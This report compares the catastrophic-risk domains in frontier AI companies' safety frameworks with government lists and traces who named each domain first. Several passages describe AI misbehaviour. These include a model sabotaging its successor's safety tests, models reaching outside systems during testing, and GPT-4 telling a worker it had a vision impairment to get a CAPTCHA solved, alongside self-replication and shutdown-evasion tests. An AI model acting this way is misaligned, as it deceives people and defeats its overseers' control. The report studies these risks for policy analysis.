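# Why company AI safety frameworks and government lists name the same catastrophic risks

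## What are safety frameworks and government risk lists?

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on the most severe risks of its own models. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current general capability, use these frameworks to state which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a specified level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025. Over the same years, governments drew up their own lists of severe AI risks in summit declarations, laws and instructions to state testing bodies.

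Company frameworks and government lists name the same few dangers, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks. Frameworks deliberately leave out most of the harms that people attribute to AI, such as biased decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves frameworks for risks that a new model makes worse than existing tools do, that could cause harm on a very large scale, that have a credible path to that harm, and that could happen too fast to reverse.

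### How a capability threshold works

A framework works by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Each threshold creates an "if-then" rule: if a model reaches it, the company must take certain precautions before going further. OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how this works.

Cyberattack is one of three areas of danger that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers. For each area, OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing dangers, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and safeguards must be in place during its development. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit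 previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also gives that rating to a model that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Tests for such an ability measure it only indirectly. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It describes evaluations with pass marks set in advance, backed by outside experts and slower third-party trials. Some of these tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also treats any one result as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model.

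OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In August 2026, Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical, and it tightened safeguards before it had a final answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports stricter isolation for work involving Astra, closer monitoring whenever the model used tools, and a halt to much of its training and testing until the systems involved met the new standard. (A separate security incident that summer had also pushed the company toward stricter safeguards.) On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The company had said that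 only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

The release depended on a second judgment about whether the risk remaining after the safeguards was acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold. OpenAI made both judgments about its own model, under rules it had written.

A company may apply safeguards when it is unsure whether a model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which it designed to hold off sophisticated non-state attackers, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that the model's improving results on weapons-related tests had prompted the precaution. Thresholds can also become harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automated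 AI research, but conceded that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A comparison between a company's list and a government's therefore applies only to the versions compared.

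### The risk domains

Five categories, or risk domains, come up again and again.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards. The fear is that a model could give a small group help that only states and specialists used to have. For example, someone with an undergraduate's training might use a model to troubleshoot failed laboratory work until they could produce a known pathogen. OpenAI concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats, and notes that building a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and classified knowledge.

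The cyberattack domain covers models that find software flaws, write code to exploit them, or run an intrusion from start to finish. A criminal group that could previously attack only one hospital or power company at a time might use such a model to attack many at the same time and disrupt essential services across a country.

Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks, acquire resources or copy itself without human help. The harm that might follow is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop. For example, Anthropic worries that a model doing much of the work at an AI company could tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety.

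AI R&D is the domain in which AI systems automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The harm is indirect, because models could gain the dangerous abilities covered by the other domains faster than anyone could prepare for them.

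Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale by deceiving or exploiting them, as in a covert campaign to swing an election. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The documents divide risks into domains differently, so two lists can share a heading but differ a good deal in what they put under it. The Frontier Model Forum counts self-improving AI under autonomy and OpenAI counts it under loss of control, while Google DeepMind's framework lists machine-learning research separately. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. For legal purposes, OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation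 of global systems.

### The kinds of government text

Government lists appear in six kinds of text, which differ mainly in whom they bind. One is the declaration, a joint political statement. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a British summit in November 2023, created no legally enforceable duties.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that companies make to governments. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, but only reputation held them to it. METR's public index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not published one. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration had not said how it would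 monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. The order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gives one government committee 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order only encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. A later president can undo an executive order. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies immediately upon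 returning to office.

A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to explain in it how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law made a voluntary industry practice mandatory in the state where many of the companies have their headquarters.

Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the duties it spells out come from the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk (the Act's term for the most severe, large-scale dangers) in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the Californian statute and the European code. It covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three areas in the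 company's Preparedness Framework.

A testing mandate sets out what a government body should look for. The American mandate, published on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Companies take part by voluntary agreement. Such a mandate puts no duty on them, but it determines which dangers the government will gather its own evidence about.

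### The bodies that recur

Two government testing bodies, called safety institutes, matter most. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests advanced models, sometimes before release, under agreements with the developers.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, also AISI for short. In June 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump then ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to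 replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law. This implies that the centre had until then existed at the discretion of the executive.

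The other two bodies are private. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every member had a framework by then, and the Forum publishes common definitions and methods for them. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI credits it with first proposing "responsible scaling policies", the earliest name for such documents. METR has also influenced the form of the company lists.

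### Why it matters whether the lists are independent

The Frontier Model Forum observes that the risks in company frameworks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions", and gives this as one reason they suit the methods of safety engineering. How strongly this agreement supports the lists depends on how it came about. Suppose that any competent body is four times as likely to list a danger if it is real as if it is not. If five such bodies examine a danger separately and all list it, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. If one body examines it and the other four copy the answer, the odds rise by a factor of four.

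Copying also means that a danger the first author overlooked will be missing from every later list, and government testers may never look for it. The lists may not be fully separate, since GovAI, a research institute, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The match has four possible explanations, and different ones may hold for different domains. Governments may have adopted categories that developers had already written into their frameworks. Developers may have built their frameworks around dangers that officials already feared or that the law required them to cover. Both may have drawn on a common source, such as the research community that was writing about catastrophic AI risk before either side published a list. Or each body may have weighed the evidence independently and reached the same conclusion, in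 which case every additional list strengthens the case that the dangers are real.

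## How closely do the two sets of lists match?

Company frameworks and government lists agree completely only on biological and chemical weapons. They nearly agree on cyberattacks, but differ much more on nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation.

The table compares five company frameworks, five government texts and one Chinese framework. "Yes" means the text treats the domain as a severe risk under its own name. "Partly" means the text covers the domain only under another heading, in a restricted form, or as a subject for further research.

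| Text | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Loss of control or autonomy | AI R&D | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
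| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

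The rows are dated because the texts keep changing. Anthropic's row follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the versions that METR compared in December 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the Californian row may now be the better guide to both laws. The British row combines the institute's own research programme with the remit that ministers announced when they renamed the institute. The row for Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, follows the first edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

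The accord is the hardest text to classify as a company or government list. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. All five companies in the table are therefore parties to it. It counts here as a government list because the president published it, but it is weak evidence of what the government would have listed alone.

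### Domain by domain

Only Anthropic's row lacks cyberattack. The company's previous policy, version 2.2, covered cyber operations and all four CBRN hazards. Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattack or for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, so the omission doesn't mean it considers cyberattack harmless. The company uses separate documents to meet legal duties that go further, including California's. It also signed the accord, under which companies should monitor their models for cybersecurity risks.

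The two American state laws cover cyberattack more narrowly than the company frameworks do. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. That clause excludes the main worry in most company frameworks, which is a criminal who uses a model as a tool. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed did not name cyberattack, but it covered serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, which would include some intrusions.

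The reverse is true of nuclear and radiological weapons. The EU Code and both state laws include them, but only two of the five companies fully do. OpenAI keeps them as a research category, meaning it studies the risk but sets no High or Critical level for it. Vocabulary may explain part of this difference. "CBRN" is a standard term in defence and emergency planning, and a law that uses it covers four hazards at once. A company that has to build a test for each hazard has more reason to separate them.

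Ten of the eleven rows include loss of control in some form. The exception is Meta, whose framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

The two sides differ most on AI R&D. Three of the five companies give it its own heading, and none of the five government texts does. The EU Code mentions AI systems that create or improve other AI systems, but only as one way in which people might lose control. The British institute's work on autonomous systems has likewise included studying whether models can build more powerful models. If automated research would speed up every other threat, as Anthropic argues, most government lists omit the domain that determines how much time there is to deal with the others.

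The lists differ on manipulation more by where they come from than by what type of organization wrote them. The EU, the British institute, the Shanghai laboratory and Google DeepMind, whose AI research is based largely in London, all include it. No American government text in the table does, for reasons a later section discusses.

### METR's comparison of twelve companies

Five companies are a small sample, but METR looked at all twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. It quoted the relevant passages and recorded which threats each policy covered. The three most common were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research.

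METR's three leading threats are not equally common in its list. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons. The exception is Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses. Ten cover offensive cyber capability, or eleven if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Only six cover automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Five have an entry for loss of control, misalignment or autonomy, almost as many as cover automated AI research. Two, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, cover manipulation.

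The companies therefore differ more in the risks they name than the best-known ones suggest. Only two risks, biological weapons and cyberattack, appear on nearly all the companies' lists. Automated AI research appears on half.

METR also searched each policy for nine structural elements. All twelve describe safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven describe how they will protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief could use to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Fewer policies include the elements that could cost a company most, such as stopping development. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia list risks without setting capability thresholds, so two companies may name the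 same risk but commit to very different responses.

### What a shared heading covers

The lists agree most closely on biological weapons, but even there the companies measure different things. They differ mainly in who they assume the attacker is, what the attacker is trying to make, and what they compare the model's help with.

OpenAI's High level concerns a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat, and OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. A model reaches the third of Microsoft's four levels if it gives a meaningful boost to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one. G42, a company based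 in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with only introductory biology knowledge.

Meta's thresholds set the most demanding test, which was whether an advanced model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, such as a small group of low-skilled people reliably carrying out complex laboratory work. A model that substantially helped such a group would not meet this test if the group could get equivalent help elsewhere.

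Under the same risk heading, the choice of baseline can decide how much danger a model appears to add. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 10 in 100 with the best AI models of 2023, and 20 in 100 with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate against the 2021 baseline but only doubles it against the 2023 one. Against a baseline like Meta's, it may add nothing if several comparable models are already on the market.

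Anthropic uses another comparison for its threshold on novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026. The company considers whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would have to recruit if it had access only to the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes, which makes it a very different attacker from OpenAI's novice.

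In SB 53, legislators start instead with the harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They then list the kinds of conduct that could lead to it, including expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Both SB 53 and the EU Code adopt the names of the risk domains but leave companies to decide what level of ability should trigger safeguards.

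The headings cover even greater differences on loss of control. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, worries about a model that can replicate and adapt on its own. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic fears sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts this analysis under "autonomy", although the model it describes need never leave the company's computers. SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user.

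These are different events. Magic's and California's lists would cover a model that copied itself to rented servers. Anthropic's would cover a model that secretly sabotaged its successor's safety tests, but whether that model had "evaded control" in California's sense is a legal question.

The accord's version is narrower still. Signatories should monitor the "alignment" of their models, roughly whether the models pursue the aims their developers intend, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that wording to a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached outside systems during testing. The other threats the accord names are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three that the American testing centre's mandate already gave as examples.

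### Putting a number on the match

The Jaccard index is a simple measure of how closely two lists agree. It is the number of domains the lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one list. The index is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

OpenAI's three tracked categories in 2025 were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The EU Code requires companies to assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The Code's four risks fill five columns of the table because CBRN takes up two.

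If we first treat AI self-improvement (AI R&D) and loss of control as separate domains, the two lists together name six domains: biological and chemical, nuclear and radiological, cyber, loss of control, AI R&D, and manipulation. Two of the six appear on both lists (biological and chemical, and cyber), so the index is 2/6, or 33%.

If AI self-improvement counts as a form of loss of control, the lists include five domains in total and share three, so the index is 3/5, or 60%.

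The index also depends on how CBRN is counted. If CBRN is one domain that OpenAI covers, the index is 2/5 (40%) with self-improvement separate and 3/4 (75%) with it merged. Four defensible ways of coding the same two lists give results from one-third to three-quarters.

It seems better to code self-improvement separately from loss of control. There is a case for merging them, since the Code's description of loss of control includes systems that autonomously improve AI models. But a company could automate its entire research staff with systems that obeyed every instruction, and capability might then rise dangerously fast without any loss of control. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for the two, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice. If they are coded separately, the match between OpenAI and the EU is modest.

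The index also depends on which company document is used. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for Californian and European regulators, raises the score to at least 4/5 because it includes harmful manipulation and places self-improvement under loss of control. A document written to satisfy a list will resemble it, so the higher score is evidence of compliance but only weak evidence of OpenAI's own priorities.

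Anthropic's published priorities moved slightly away from the EU's list after the Code came out. Version 2.2 of its framework, as METR recorded it, shared three of six domains with the Code, while version 3.4 shares two of six. Between those versions, Anthropic added loss of control and dropped cyberattack, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons.

The index gives every domain the same weight, which is a weakness. A list that omitted manipulation would lose as many points as one that omitted biological weapons.

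### How selective the shared core is

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has said that a consensus is emerging on the risks that frameworks should manage. Its taxonomy centres on CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, which is a fair description of the table's fuller columns. But the Forum's members wrote many of these frameworks, and the association exists partly to help them agree, so it is describing a process it takes part in.

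The Chinese evidence is more interesting because the Shanghai laboratory isn't a member of the Forum and didn't sign the accord. For its 2025 report, the laboratory tested recent models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area it set a "red line" that no model should cross and a "yellow line" as an early warning.

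No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most did cross it for persuasion and manipulation, and for biological and chemical risks the researchers could not rule out that most had. By this laboratory's tests, then, one of the two clearest warnings in mid-2025 came from a domain that four of the five companies in the table leave out. (The models have improved a great deal since, and the cyber result in particular is out of date.)

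The laboratory's seven areas closely match the Western headings. The American and British frameworks were already public when its researchers did this work, so the match is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks.

A much broader comparison shows how much all these lists leave out. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, Zeng, Klyman, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected every risk they could find in eight government policies, from the EU, the United States and China, and in sixteen company policies. They merged duplicates and arranged the rest in four levels, calling the result AIR 2024. The top level has four groups: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. These divide into 16 categories, then 45, and finally 314 specific risks.

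Most of the 314 have nothing to do with catastrophe. They include hate speech, invasions of privacy, discrimination and many kinds of fraud. The company documents in this study were largely rules about what customers may do with a model, and companies write those rules for different purposes than safety frameworks. Both companies and governments worry about far more than the six domains in the table.

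The table's columns are the domains that recur, so it is bound to make the lists look alike. It leaves out risks that appear on only a few lists. METR recorded that Cohere's policy covered child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and that Nvidia's covered unlawful discrimination at scale. When British ministers renamed their institute, they also asked it to consider fraud and child sexual abuse.

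By a rough calculation, OpenAI's list and the EU Code's match no better than chance within the catastrophic core. OpenAI tracks three of the six domains in the table, and the EU Code covers five. If both had picked at random from those six, they would share two and a half on average (3 × 5 ÷ 6). They share two, the fewest possible for lists of those lengths.

If both had instead picked at random from a longer menu of 45 risks, the number at the third level of AIR 2024, they would share only a third of a domain on average (3 × 5 ÷ 45). An overlap of two is six times that. The example is only illustrative, since the table's domains do not line up exactly with the 45 categories. It does show that companies and governments agree on putting a handful of extreme dangers on a separate list from other worries about AI. They differ a good deal over which extreme dangers belong there.

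## Who named each risk domain first?

Governments were treating weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as security threats decades before the first AI safety framework. Companies and governments both took the idea of losing control of AI from academic and non-profit researchers. Automated AI research is the only domain that companies listed first, though they took the idea from older literature. It is unclear who listed manipulation first.

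Who named a risk first depends largely on how broadly the category is defined. Governments have long worried about biological weapons, but the narrower claim that a chatbot could help someone make one appeared in company documents several months before it appeared in government AI policies.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The treaties behind this category opened for signature in 1968 (nuclear), 1972 (biological) and 1993 (chemical). In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to keep such weapons away from non-state groups. In 2010 the US government asked companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Today's biological thresholds reflect the fear that a small group could acquire weapons only states used to have, and that fear was already shaping policy more than a decade before ChatGPT.

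Officials also had a part in the best-known early demonstration linking AI to such weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, invited a small American drug-discovery company to speak at a conference on the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the company's researchers set their software to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the software identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The experiment, which the company published in 2022, used a narrow chemistry system, not a general-purpose model.

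OpenAI appears to have been the first company to test a language model against all four CBRN hazards. It described the tests in the *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks released with GPT-4 in March 2023. The company had started recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. Some of them put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 cut the research time by several hours with no loss of accuracy. However, it often gave vague or wrong answers, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI used NATO's definition of weapons proliferation, which names the three treaties.

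Anthropic was doing similar work at the same time. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) reported that the company had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who tried to draw dangerous information out of its model. Anthropic concluded that the help a model could give was probably small but growing fast, and might become a real danger within two to three years. It described national security as an area "that governments are naturally familiar with" and noted the expertise already available there.

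Some of the experts worked for several companies. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that his firm had worked with the developers of leading models since February 2023, testing the models for biological misuse, designing evaluations and running controlled experiments. Gryphon had earlier worked for the US National Institutes of Health, assessing the risks of "gain-of-function" virus research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The companies were therefore buying expertise that government programmes had helped to build.

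Government texts on AI began to cover biological risk that autumn. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made biological threats a focus of model testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold for biological models was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The EU's AI Act and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul also covered biological risk.

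Governments clearly named the CBRN category first, but those that listed it in late 2023 may have relied on companies for evidence that chatbots posed CBRN risks. The GPT-4 tests preceded Biden's order by seven months, and Anthropic was already sharing its findings with officials in July.

That evidence is only part of the case, because much of the reasoning is older than language models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for the company's focus on biology. An outbreak can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered the barriers to making a weapon. Biosecurity specialists could have made both points without mentioning AI.

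### Cyberattack

Governments have an even clearer claim to have named cyber risk first. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by funding the first computer emergency response team. The United States created a military Cyber Command in 2009. In 2016 NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations, and DARPA ran a contest in which automated systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own without human help.

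Researchers were also linking AI with hacking well before the frameworks. Automated cyberattacks were one of the main concerns in a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, whose 26 authors came from universities, non-profits, OpenAI and elsewhere. To test GPT-4, OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity experts, who found that the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

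The companies' first frameworks borrowed defence vocabulary. Google DeepMind wrote that severe attacks on high-impact targets required expertise and effort "across the cyber kill-chain", a passage METR quoted in its November 2024 comparison of frameworks. The US defence contractor Lockheed Martin had adapted the term from military usage in 2011.

### Loss of control and self-replication

The worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines comes from academic writing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in 1960, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. At least one government had noticed by September 2021, when Britain promised in its National AI Strategy to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The promise was one sentence long and gave officials nothing to test.

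The test came from a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose small evaluation team later became independent as METR. Beth Barnes, who led the team, wrote that it was concentrating on whether a model could gain resources by itself and evade human control. In an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she said she wanted someone to check that such systems were safe before anyone built them, and certainly before they had access to the internet.

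OpenAI gave ARC early versions of GPT-4, which ARC connected to a simple program that let the model run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether this system, with a small amount of money and a rented server, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people online for odd jobs. In one exercise the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

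ARC concluded from these preliminary tests that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own. OpenAI called the risk speculative and noted that ARC had tested an earlier version of the model, without giving it extra training for the tasks. METR's website dates the team's public update to 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release.

The team, now using the name ARC Evals, published its first full report that August and described partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named the danger "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined it as an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. Their agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve tasks.

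Company policies followed. Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, a model would reach the next safety level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and "model autonomy". Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

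Companies and governments most likely took this domain from a common source. Companies gave ARC access to their models and governments later cited its results, but neither devised the test.

### Two research papers from 2023

Two papers listed the domains together before any company had a framework. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. They counted harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as extreme.

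In July, Anderljung and colleagues gave a shorter list of examples. A frontier model might let a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons. It might also spread highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, provide unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities, or evade human control. They argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments should consider licensing.

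Both papers had authors from companies, universities and non-profits. The table counts authors by their stated affiliations, so an author with two kinds of employer appears in two rows.

| Affiliation | Shevlane and colleagues (21 authors) | Anderljung and colleagues (24 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| Cohere For AI (Cohere's research lab) | 0 | 1 |
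| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2 | 4 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 1 | 1 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment Research Center | 1 | 0 |
| Other think tanks and foundations | 0 | 6 |
| Universities and academic institutes | 4 | 8 |
| Akin Gump (law firm) | 0 | 2 |

The universities for the first paper were Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal. Those for the second were Toronto, Cambridge, Harvard, Virginia, Washington and UCLA. The other think tanks and foundations were the Center for a New American Security, Brookings, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Convergence Analysis and the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation.

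Thirteen of the first paper's 21 authors were company staff, compared with only eight of the second paper's 24. A ninth author of the second paper had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Seven people signed both papers, and nobody on either gave a government affiliation. The second paper states that being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim, or the backing of that person's employer.

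A phrase in the second paper reappears almost unchanged in Biden's executive order. The order defined the powerful models it covered by their potential for three dangers: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Less than four months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written "through means of deception and obfuscation". The phrase is unusual enough that whoever drafted the order had probably read the paper or worked from a source that Anderljung and colleagues had also used.

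The drafters copied only part of the list. They widened "biological or chemical weapons" to all four CBRN hazards and left out disinformation. I think the overlap is the strongest single piece of evidence that a list moved from researchers to a government in 2023, but it concerns one definition in one order.

### The British paper of October 2023

The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, groups the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include biased decisions and lost jobs, so the paper covers far more than the company frameworks. Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and disinformation.

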